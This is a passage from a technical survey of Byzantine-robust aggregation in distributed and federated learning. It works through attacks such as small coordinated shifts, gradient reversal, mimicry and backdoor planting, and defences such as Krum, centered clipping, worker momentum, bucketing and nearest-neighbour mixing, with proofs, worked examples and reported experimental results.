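*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes a faster filter, RandEigen, and tests it against seven attacks, including HIDRA. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that RandEigen uses random projections to estimate the direction of greatest variance and runs in time roughly proportional to nd. It also stops when the largest variance settles, so the server need not know the honest variance beforehand.

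### Directions from earlier rounds

*SpectralKrum* (December 2025) deals with the shortage of clients by taking its directions from the past. The server keeps the last 50 aggregated updates, discards those with the most extreme lengths, and finds the main directions in which the rest vary, 50 by default. It projects each new update onto these directions and runs Krum's scoring on the short vectors that result. It then drops any selected update with an unusually large component outside the 50 directions and averages the others. The server needs no data and no record of individual clients. (The description leaves one puzzle. The default settings keep only 40 past updates, too few to define 50 directions, and the text prescribes the coordinate-wise median in that case.)

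The tests used CIFAR-10 and a network of about 10,000 parameters. The 100 clients held very different mixtures of classes, and ten took part in each round. The table gives the accuracy with two attackers, in per cent, averaged over all training rounds.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | False labels | Shift within honest spread | Slow drift | Imitation of honest directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
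| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 26.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 39.6 |
| DnC-PMF | 51.6 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 51.1 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 49.7 |

DnC-PMF is an older spectral method that takes its directions from the current round. The last two attacks target spectral defences. In one, the attackers gradually distort the server's stored history, and in the other they keep their updates mostly within the directions that honest updates follow. *SpectralKrum* claims to match or exceed DnC-PMF and Multi-Krum against both attacks, but its own figures put it slightly below DnC-PMF and at most a rounding error ahead of Multi-Krum in each case. It clearly beats the geometric median only against imitation. It also takes 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 8 milliseconds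 for Multi-Krum.

The paper acknowledges that SpectralKrum's check for unusual components cannot detect clients that train on false labels or shift their updates within the spread of honest updates, because these clients stay inside the directions that honest training uses. The method weakens backdoors but does not eliminate them, and attackers who track the server's directions as training proceeds might defeat it more thoroughly than those in the tests. With no attackers, its average accuracy was 13 points below that of the geometric median.

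## Small repeated shifts, and the use of momentum against them

No check on a single round can reliably identify a false update that lies within the normal spread of honest ones. Such an update does little harm in one round, but an attacker can push in the same direction every round, while the random errors in honest updates mostly cancel over time. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg based an attack on this difference in *A Little Is Enough*, and researchers still use it to test robust rules.

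Suppose both Byzantine workers in the seven-worker example send 0.7. The lowest honest value is also 0.7, which is 1.4 standard deviations below the honest mean of 1.0.

| Rule | Result | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging five updates | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plain average | 0.914 | 0.086 |

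Krum selects 0.7 because three workers now send that value. Each of them has two neighbours at distance zero, so its score is 0.04, compared with 0.0725 for the worker that sent 0.9. The plain average comes closest to the honest mean because it includes the high value of 1.35, which the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum both discard as an outlier.

### How large a shift can be

To control a median, the attacker needs a majority on its side. It can get one without controlling half the workers if a few honest values happen to lie even further out than its own. The number of honest workers it needs is

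h = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

The attacker then looks for the largest z such that about h workers should lie more than z standard deviations from the mean, assuming a normal distribution. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, h is 2, or 4% of the workers. In a normal distribution, 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so every Byzantine worker sends the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations in each coordinate. (This slightly overstates the safe range, because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues later ran the attack with a formula that counts only honest workers, which would give 1.43 here.)

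If all workers draw data from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' updates without seeing them, by computing honest updates on its own machines.

Krum can also select these vectors, for the same reason that it can select a vector with a large error in one coordinate. If a false update differs from the honest mean by less than one standard deviation in every coordinate, it is typically closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. Identical copies from other Byzantine workers lower its score further.

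### What the attack did in 2019

*A Little Is Enough* first measured how much damage a shift of this size could do if every worker applied it. Shifting every parameter by one standard deviation reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST, with a network of about 80,000 parameters, and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, with a network of about a million.

In the attack, about 20% of the 51 workers shifted their CIFAR-10 parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell in relative terms by 66% with Krum (to about 20%), 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging (to about 43%). With Krum, 5% of the workers were enough to reduce accuracy by a third.

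On MNIST, 12 of the 51 workers shifted their parameters by 1.5 standard deviations, and the rules ranked in the same order. The formula above allows a shift of only about 0.6 standard deviations for 12 workers in 51. But Bulyan's first step keeps 27 updates, and if all 12 false ones are among them, the formula allows about 1.45. This may be why Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean alone, which it uses as its second step.

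Averaging did best because honest workers diluted the shift to 0.36 standard deviations. It is still unsafe, because a single worker can ruin the average by sending a huge vector. An attacker that does not know which rule the server uses could have one worker send such a vector and the others send small shifts.

An attacker can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor. It trains the model on images containing the trigger, with a penalty for moving any parameter far from the honest mean, and then clips any parameter that falls outside the range. When the attacker controlled 12 of 51 workers and used a range of 0.2 standard deviations, a bright square in the corner of an MNIST image produced the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. Under plain averaging, the trigger worked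 36.9% of the time with these settings, and every time with a wider range and more weight on the backdoor.

### Turning a step against the gradient

A robust rule may keep its output close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argued that a rule should also satisfy

⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0

where g is the true gradient and E F the expected output. This is a weaker form of the inequality that Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum. Their proof holds only while the noise is small compared with the gradient, so late in training an attacker may be able to reverse the direction.

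In one attack, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the mean of the honest updates. The best ε depends on the aggregation rule. A large ε works well against the median. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1, but two Byzantine workers sending −4 and −2 make the median −0.1. The false values have to stay close to the honest ones to work against Krum. If six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers send −0.1, Krum selects −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

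Both examples include honest values near or below zero. In the seven-worker example, by contrast, all honest values are well above zero, and two attackers cannot make either rule return a negative number. Xie and colleagues prove that, for the median with a bare majority of honest workers, a successful attack exists once every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 12 Byzantine workers among 25, this threshold is 0.29σ. The gradient shrinks when training goes well, so it will eventually fall below the threshold.

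They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers and 25 workers. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed for ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. With 11, Krum failed for ε from 0.1 to 1 but withstood ε = 10. The paper plots the accuracy losses but doesn't give the numbers. Earlier tests had missed the weakness, partly because the Krum experiments used a reversed, greatly enlarged gradient, which Krum easily rejects. Attackers made up nearly half the workers in these tests, and both 2019 papers used small image models, so their results don't show how well the attacks would work at production scale.

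### Why the server has to know who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the problem if its output stays the same when the updates within each round are shuffled. This includes Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and all the medians. It also includes methods that store past aggregates but not who contributed to them, such as SpectralKrum.

The proof constructs two training problems that such a server cannot distinguish. Suppose the model has one parameter, x, and up to 60 of the 600 workers may be Byzantine.

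- In the honest problem, nobody attacks. One sample in 60 produces the gradient x − 7.75, and all others produce x. The average gradient is x − 0.13, so the best value of x is 0.13.
- In the attacked problem, honest workers always send x, so the best value is 0. Each round, about ten Byzantine workers send x − 7.75 to imitate the rare samples.

Either way, the server receives about ten copies of x − 7.75 and 590 copies of x. Because it doesn't know who sent which, it has to end training at the same x in both problems, and that x must be wrong in at least one. The number of rare samples varies by chance, but 60 Byzantine workers have at least an even chance of keeping the imitation perfect for over a million rounds.

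In general, the method's expected loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

(f/n) · dσ² / μ

on some problem, where μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. More rounds of training do not reduce this error, and it grows without limit as the curve flattens.

A record of the senders would distinguish the two problems. After ten rounds of the honest problem, about 93 different workers will have sent x − 7.75, whereas in the attacked problem the number cannot exceed 60. This works only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If the attacker could control a different group in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, to stop attackers from posing as other workers or inventing new ones. Ten hospitals could easily do this, but if a phone takes part only once, there are no earlier messages from it to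 use.

### Worker momentum

The server does not have to keep the history itself. Each worker can store a running average of its own gradients, called its momentum, and send that instead of the latest gradient gᵢ:

new mᵢ = β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

With β = 0.9, a worker adds a tenth of the new gradient to nine tenths of its old momentum. Suppose the true gradient stays the same and the noise is independent from round to round. The variance of the momentum is then the variance of one gradient multiplied by

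(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β) / (1 + β)

For β = 0.9 this is 0.1/1.9, or 1/19, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 4.4. For β = 0.99 the variance falls to 1/199 of its original value and the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 14.

In the seven-worker example, momentum of 0.9 would reduce the honest standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.05. Averaging over rounds does not reduce a shift that is the same in every round, so a Byzantine worker that keeps sending 0.7 would be 6.2 standard deviations from the honest mean instead of 1.4. To stay within 1.4 standard deviations, the attacker would have to send about 0.93. If Krum selects that value, the error is 0.07 instead of 0.3.

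The workers have to apply the momentum. If the server applies it to the aggregate after each round, the method still doesn't track which worker sent which update, so the lower bound still holds. Byzantine workers can ignore the momentum formula and send anything, but they cannot stop the honest workers' updates from becoming more similar.

A drawback of momentum is that it includes gradients from earlier versions of the model, so it lags behind the current gradient. A larger β brings honest workers' momentum vectors closer together but can move their mean further from the current gradient. Proofs therefore tie β to the learning rate. With a smaller learning rate, the model changes more slowly, so old gradients stay useful for longer and β can be closer to 1.

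### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the aggregate from the previous round, and limits how far each update can pull it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of v counts in full, as in an average. If an update is farther away, the server shortens its difference from v to length τ but keeps the direction. The table shows one step for the seven workers, with v = 0.9, τ = 0.3 and two Byzantine workers that send −20.

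| Update | Difference from 0.9 | Clipped difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| −20 (each of two) | −20.9 | −0.3 |

The clipped differences add up to −0.25. Dividing by seven gives −0.036, so the new v is 0.864, and it would be the same if the Byzantine workers sent −200. Each Byzantine worker can move the result by at most τ/n, or 0.043. The server can repeat the step with the new v, and in this example v would settle at about 0.84.

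A step takes time proportional to n, whereas Krum's time grows with n². Because the result is a sum of clipped vectors, Karimireddy and colleagues consider the rule compatible with secure aggregation. The clipping would then have to happen before the server adds the vectors, and something would have to stop malicious workers from skipping it.

For a single round, the theorem assumes that at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. Let ρ² be the expected squared distance between two honest updates. After l clipping steps, the expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most

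3 · (9.7 f/n)ˡ · (initial squared distance) + 4000 · (f/n) · ρ²

The first term shrinks at every step, but by only 3% when f/n = 0.1. The second term is then 400ρ², which is a very loose limit because a single honest update would normally lie much closer to the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants. The bound is useful because it is proportional to ρ², which momentum can reduce.

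With momentum and a suitable learning rate, the average squared gradient over T rounds is of order

√( (dσ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

It falls towards zero as T grows, so the error that no order-blind method can avoid disappears. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the expression in the second bracket is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without an attack. Ignoring constants, training would need 11 times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. The proof requires a smooth loss, a fixed set of Byzantine workers, and honest gradients that are independent and correct on average, with bounded variance. All honest workers must also draw from the same data distribution.

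The experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32. Without momentum, the small-shift attack considerably reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centered clipping, which stores the last aggregate but nothing about individual workers. Momentum of 0.9 or 0.99 generally improved all the rules. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and against both 2019 attacks its accuracy came close to that of training without attackers. For most of these tests, the paper's main text gives the number of Byzantine workers as 5 and its appendix gives 11. Either number exceeds the tenth of workers that the proof allows.

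A server can also keep its own record of workers' past behavior. Safeguard, a method from 2021, uses this history to exclude workers whose past updates look wrong, but the exclusion starts only in the next round. When four of ten workers suddenly sent enormous random vectors, Safeguard applied them once, and training never recovered. Centered clipping limited the same vectors immediately. Safeguard has a stronger convergence guarantee, however. It is proven to converge to a local minimum, while the proof for centered clipping allows training to end at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

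### Momentum with other rules

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that momentum also works with six rules other than centered clipping, with convergence whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The proof requires only that, for every group of n − f updates, the distance between the rule's output and the group's mean is at most λ times the group's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its updates. Momentum draws the honest updates together, which shrinks their diameter and so reduces the error an attacker can cause.

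After T rounds, the expected squared gradient is of order

√( (dσ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) )

The table gives the λ proved for each rule with 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and a model of at least 360 parameters. No rule can have a λ below 0.11 in this setting.

| Rule | λ |
|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0.22 |
| Geometric median | 2.01 |
| Krum, slightly adapted | 2.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.11 |
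| Mean around the median | 4.22 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.54 |

Minimum diameter averaging has the best λ, but it requires searching for the most compact group, which Blanchard and colleagues considered too slow. Here the server would have to compare 17 trillion groups. Mean around the median averages the n − f values nearest to the median in each coordinate. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with λ², so the guarantee for the coordinate-wise median requires about 26 times as many rounds as the one for Krum. These are upper bounds and may not reflect how the rules perform in practice.

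Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST with 15 workers and CIFAR-10 with 25, using four attacks, including both from 2019. With five Byzantine workers and no momentum, the small-shift attack badly damaged training. With momentum at β = 0.99, the rules they could run achieved accuracy similar to training without an attack, under all four attacks. Momentum did not help when a rule lacked the diameter property. On CIFAR-10, one such rule, based on the length of updates, did equally badly with and without momentum.

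These experiments also make centered clipping look less dependable. With β = 0.99 it resisted the small-shift attack but did much worse when Byzantine workers trained on false labels, although it could perform well with β = 0.9. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that its theory requires the server to know how noisy honest gradients are to set τ. Karimireddy and colleagues had found accuracy stable for τ from 0.1 to 1,000, but they ran that test without momentum.

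### How much error the noise must leave

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse training with any (f, κ)-robust rule, both with and without worker momentum. If all honest workers have the same data distribution, training without momentum ends with an average squared gradient of order

κ · dσ²

however long it runs. For Krum with 100 workers and f = 10, the best proven κ was 6.56. With worker momentum, this term disappears from the final error. The convergence rate stays the same, with the remaining terms shrinking like 1/√T.

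In their proof, the learning rate falls as the planned number of rounds, T, grows, and β rises. At the largest learning rate they allow, β is 1 − 1/√T. For 10,000 rounds, β is 0.99, which leaves the momentum with 1/199 of the variance of a single gradient. For a million rounds, β is 0.999, which leaves 1/1,999. Each new gradient is as noisy as before, but less of that noise remains in the momentum to conceal an attacker's shifts.

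Ruan and colleagues also prove that the κdσ² term is tight for training without momentum. For any κ, they construct an (f, κ)-robust rule and a training problem that together produce an error of this order. Their artificial rule shifts the mean of the honest updates in the same direction every round, by as much as the definition of robustness allows. The proof needs only two workers, both honest. This result means that no analysis based on κ alone can guarantee a smaller error, but a real rule such as Krum might still do better than its κ implies. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit for all order-blind rules, but it is of order (f/n) · dσ², or 0.1dσ² in this example. Without momentum, the unavoidable error from Krum's noise could lie anywhere between that limit and κdσ².

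In an experiment on MNIST, 17 honest workers with similar data each used one example per step. Even with no attack, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum brought them close to it. Ruan and colleagues then gave the workers very different mixtures of digits and made four of them Byzantine. Momentum still reduced the error under every attack, including small shifts, but a gap remained because averaging over rounds does not remove the differences between honest workers' data.

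## When honest workers hold different data

A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly would send different updates even if each computed its gradient over all its records, without noise. Momentum does not remove these differences. An honest worker with unusual data and a Byzantine worker that pretends to have unusual data can send the same updates in every round, so a server that never sees the data cannot tell them apart.

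### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose the model has one parameter, x, and each worker's loss is ½(x − c)², where c is the value that best fits that worker's data. The worker's gradient is then x − c. The server receives updates from 100 workers, up to 10 of whom may be Byzantine. In every round, 90 workers send x, as if their c were 0, and 10 send x − 9, as if their c were 9. These updates can arise in two ways.

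- The ten workers with c = 9 are Byzantine. All honest workers agree, and the best model is x = 0.
- The ten workers with c = 9 are honest, and ten of the others are Byzantine but behave as if their c were 0. The honest group then has 80 workers with c = 0 and ten with c = 9, so the best model is x = 1.

The server ends training at the same x in both worlds, and in at least one of them x is at least 0.5 from the best model. Recording which worker sent each update, which exposed the imitation of rare samples in the previous section, doesn't help here because each worker sends the same kind of update throughout. Longer training and larger batches don't help either, since the gradients are already exact.

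The general bound follows from the same steps. Let D be the distance between the two values of c, and let p = f/(n − f) be the share of the honest group that is unusual in the second world. The honest gradients then have a variance of G² = p(1 − p)D², and the best models in the two worlds are pD apart. In at least one world, the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient at the final model is therefore no smaller than

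(pD/2)² = ¼ · p/(1 − p) · G² = ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

In the example, G² is 8 and f/(n − 2f) is 0.125, which gives 0.25, the square of 0.5. When Byzantine workers are a small minority, the bound is of order (f/n)G². Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a bound of this order for every training algorithm, including randomized ones, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020).

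### Differences that grow with the gradient

The number G has to limit the differences between honest workers' gradients at every setting of the parameters, and for some simple problems no such number exists. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest workers and one parameter, θ. One worker's gradient is θ, and the other's is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

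They therefore use a weaker condition, (G, B)-dissimilarity. If gᵢ is the true gradient of honest worker i and ḡ is the average over the honest group H, the condition is

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

G limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, where ḡ is zero. B allows for extra disagreement that shrinks as training approaches that model. Setting B = 0 gives the older condition. The two workers above satisfy the new condition with G = 0 and B² = 1, because the variance of their gradients equals the square of their average gradient, θ/2.

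Disagreement that disappears by the end of training may sound harmless, but Allouah and colleagues prove that it lowers the breakdown point from 1/2 to

1 / (2 + B²)

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Ten hospitals train a model in which one parameter matters only for a rare disease. Eight hospitals have no patients with the disease, so their gradient for this parameter is zero. The other two do have such patients, but the value that best fits the records is 0 at one hospital and 1,000 at the other. Only these two hospitals have evidence about the parameter, and one of them may be lying. The earlier argument about two equal halves therefore applies to them, and the error has no upper limit.

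The nine honest hospitals nevertheless satisfy the condition with G = 0. Eight send 0 and one sends a gradient g, so their average is g/9 and their variance is 8g²/81, which is eight times the square of the average. So B² is 8, and the breakdown point is one in ten. With three hospitals, one of them without patients, the same calculation gives B² = 1 and a breakdown point of one in three.

Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient at the end of training can still be as large as ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

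| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine workers among 100 | Unavoidable squared gradient with 9 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.027 G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.031 G² |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 | 0.225 G² |

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² need not exceed 2L/μ − 1, where L is the highest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ is, roughly, the lowest curvature of the average loss. This bound allows B² = 8 once L is 4.5 times μ.

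They also prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches an average squared gradient of κG²/(1 − κB²), as long as κB² is below 1. This upper bound would match the lower bound up to a constant if κ equaled its minimum possible value, f/(n − 2f), but they know of no rule that achieves that value. For Krum with 100 workers and f = 10, the smallest proven κ is 6.56, so the guarantee holds only for B² below 0.15, although the breakdown formula would allow any B² below 8.

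Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit. They added one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, all combined with a preparatory step described below, stopped converging once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A quarter is the breakdown point for B² = 2, whereas the older theory predicted no failure below one half.

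If G is zero, the error that training cannot remove is also zero. G is zero when some model fits every honest worker's data perfectly, as a large enough neural network often can. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then converges to the optimum if B² is small compared with n/f. A perfect fit is plausible for photographs with consistent labels. It is less plausible for a phone keyboard, since two people may finish the same sentence differently and no single prediction suits both.

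### Honest workers whose updates count for nothing

The two worlds also show that a robust rule may ignore an honest minority. Since an (f, κ)-robust rule must return any update that n − f workers agree on, an operator who sets f to 10 accepts that ten honest workers with unusual data may have no influence on the model. In practice the majority never agrees exactly, so a minority may keep some influence, but popular rules can ignore groups much larger than f.

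Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this without any attacker. They divided MNIST among 20 honest workers and made each digit class rarer than the one before. When every worker held a fair sample, the median, the geometric median and Krum all reached about 98% accuracy. When the data differed between workers, accuracy fell to between 80% and 90%, because the models learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches fix the similar failure described earlier, but they do not help here, because a worker that holds only common digits will never send a gradient for a rare one.

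An attacker can make the problem worse with what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine worker copies the update of the same honest worker in every round. The copied update is genuine, so no test of its content can reject it, but the copies form a cluster around one worker's data, and the aggregation rule gives less weight to everyone else's. With five copiers among 25 workers, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while plain averaging still reached 93%. Averaging loses little accuracy because each copy is a reasonable update with a weight of 1/25.

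### Bucketing

To stop a rule from ignoring the same workers every time, Karimireddy and colleagues mix the updates before aggregating them. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It puts the n updates in random order.
2. It cuts the list into buckets of s updates and averages each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as Krum or a median, to the averages.

Suppose all 100 workers are honest, 80 send 0 and 20 send 1. The mean is 0.2, but the median is 0. With random buckets of four, about 60% of the buckets contain at least one worker that sent 1, so the median of the 25 bucket averages is usually 0.25. This method resembles the median of means described earlier, but it regroups the workers at random in every round.

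Bucketing divides the expected variance among honest inputs by s but, like median of means, can multiply the Byzantine share by s. For example, with 10 Byzantine workers among 100, buckets of two can leave 10 of the 50 averages bad. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a suitable s reduces the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median to the order of the Byzantine share f/n times the honest variance, which is the best possible order. For Krum, the proof requires fewer than a quarter of the workers to be Byzantine.

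The table shows the accuracy in their two tests, in per cent, with s = 2.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

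Centered clipping hardly needs the help, because a shortened update still has some influence.

The proof covers only the average over random orders. An unlucky order can put the Byzantine workers in separate buckets and group honest workers with similar data together. Bucketing then raises the Byzantine share without any benefit. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from 1/2 to 1/4.

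### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a deterministic form of mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, counting itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. At least n − f of the updates are honest, so the averaging brings the honest workers' updates much closer together.

Suppose five honest workers send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their mean is 4, and the worker that sent 10 has unusual data. Two Byzantine workers join them, so each update is replaced by the average of five updates. The table shows the results for an obvious attack and a careful one.

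| Original update | After mixing, if both Byzantine workers send −20 | After mixing, if both send 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Byzantine (each of two) | −6.8 | 1.4 |

In the obvious attack, the five updates nearest to each honest worker's update are the five honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest update with their mean, 4. The median of the original values is 2, but the median after mixing is 4, which gives the unusual worker its full weight.

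In the careful attack, the Byzantine values lie closer to the majority than 10 does, so they replace it in four of the five honest averages. Mixing raises Krum's output from 1 to 1.4, a small improvement, but lowers the median from 2 to 1.4, further from the honest mean. Mixing limits the worst-case error but does not reduce the error for every set of updates.

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing followed by the rule has a coefficient of at most

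κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For a rule such as Krum, whose κ stays near 6 even with very few Byzantine workers, this makes the coefficient shrink in proportion to f/n, which is the best possible order. The coefficient is still well above the floor because of the constant 8. The table applies the formula to the best proven coefficient for Krum with 100 workers.

| Byzantine workers f | Krum | Mixing, then Krum | Floor for any rule |
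|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.89 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 6.15 | 3.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6.56 | 6.72 | 0.125 |

With 10 Byzantine workers, mixing makes the proven coefficient slightly worse. Wang and colleagues note that mixing improves the guarantee only when f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the best possible order, at most 0.84 for f = 10, so there is no theoretical reason to mix before using it.

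The experimental results are more favourable than the theory. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest workers very different mixtures of digits. They used worker momentum throughout and ran five attacks, including mimic and stronger versions of the two 2019 attacks. The table gives each rule's percentage accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Training without attackers reached 98%.

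| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Four attackers among 17 workers is far above one ninth, so the proven bound must be loose in cases like this. Even the trimmed mean gained more than 50 points with mixing. But mixing did not always give the best result. Against small shifts, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing, and against reversed gradients it did better with bucketing than with mixing. The set-up also put bucketing at a disadvantage. Grouping 17 workers in pairs gives nine buckets, and four attackers can corrupt four of them. A trimmed mean that drops four values at each end then keeps only the median.

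Mixing needs the same access as Krum and takes time of the same order, n²d.

### When the attacker can only change labels

If malicious workers train correctly but on false labels, the plain average can be a better choice than a robust rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, when the workers' data differ enough, the average's error under label poisoning is of the best possible order. Its experiments support the conclusion that robust rules do not always beat the average.

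A rough calculation shows why plain averaging can have a better guarantee than a robust rule when poisoned workers only falsify labels. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the size of the input limits how much a false label can change an example's gradient. Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean. If f of n workers are poisoned, they shift the plain average by at most (f/n)A. With 10 poisoned workers among 100, the squared error is at most 0.01A². A robust rule guarantees only that the squared error is at most κG², where G measures the spread of honest gradients and κ is at least 0.125 here. The average therefore has the better guarantee once G² exceeds 0.08A². If each worker holds a single class, honest gradients may already differ about as much as false labels could make them, and G is then close to A.

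This is consistent with the lower bound. In the two worlds, the ten unusual workers are about 3.2G from the others, and false labels cannot move a gradient that far once G is more than about a third of A.

The average's advantage depends on both conditions. In the earlier tests by Yin and colleagues, all workers had similar data, and the robust rules withstood false labels much better than the average did. An attacker that can also enlarge its inputs or multiply its update is not bound by the limit A. The average is therefore a reasonable choice when the main worry is careless annotators, but a federated server usually cannot restrict a malicious client to changing its labels. The choice of robust rule also matters. In the MNIST tests by Allouah and colleagues, false labels reduced accuracy to 13% with Krum and 37% with the trimmed mean, but both stayed above 93% when mixing was added.

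*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) takes up a reply from research on Byzantine robustness. Every update in the two worlds is the true gradient of some loss, so a malicious worker can send x − 9 in every round just by training correctly on invented records that fit the value 9. If attackers can choose their data freely, the error of order (f/n)G² is therefore unavoidable under data poisoning too. A rule that achieves this order against arbitrary updates is then also optimal, up to a constant, against poisoned data.

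### Replacing the assumptions

Approaches proposed in 2026 to get around these limits each replace one assumption with others. Ruan and colleagues no longer require exact gradients. They prove that training with noisy gradients and worker momentum still reaches an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²), and that no analysis based on κ, G and B alone can improve on this. Their result still requires κB² < 1.

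Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, remove that requirement for regression by calculating G and B from the data. In linear regression, G² is the spread between the clients' true parameters plus a sampling error. B² is of order 1/τ, where τ is the number of examples a client uses per round, so a large enough τ makes κB² small for any fixed κ. Each client must therefore draw a large batch of new examples every round, and its input features must be uncorrelated and have the same scale. These conditions exclude the case that lowered the breakdown point, in which eight hospitals had no data about the rare disease. The error from differences between the clients' true parameters remains, multiplied by κ.

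Wang and colleagues change the aggregation rule. They show that centered clipping settles at a biased point when honest workers' data differ, because it shortens a distant false update to a fixed length but never removes it. Their rule gives zero weight to any update farther than τ from the current estimate, where τ is now a distance, as in clipping. In the earlier seven-worker example with τ = 0.3, it would settle at 0.91, closer to the honest mean of 1.0 than the 0.84 from clipping. But it would ignore the honest worker that sent 1.35, while clipping only shortens that worker's update. To set τ, the server also has to estimate how far apart honest updates lie.

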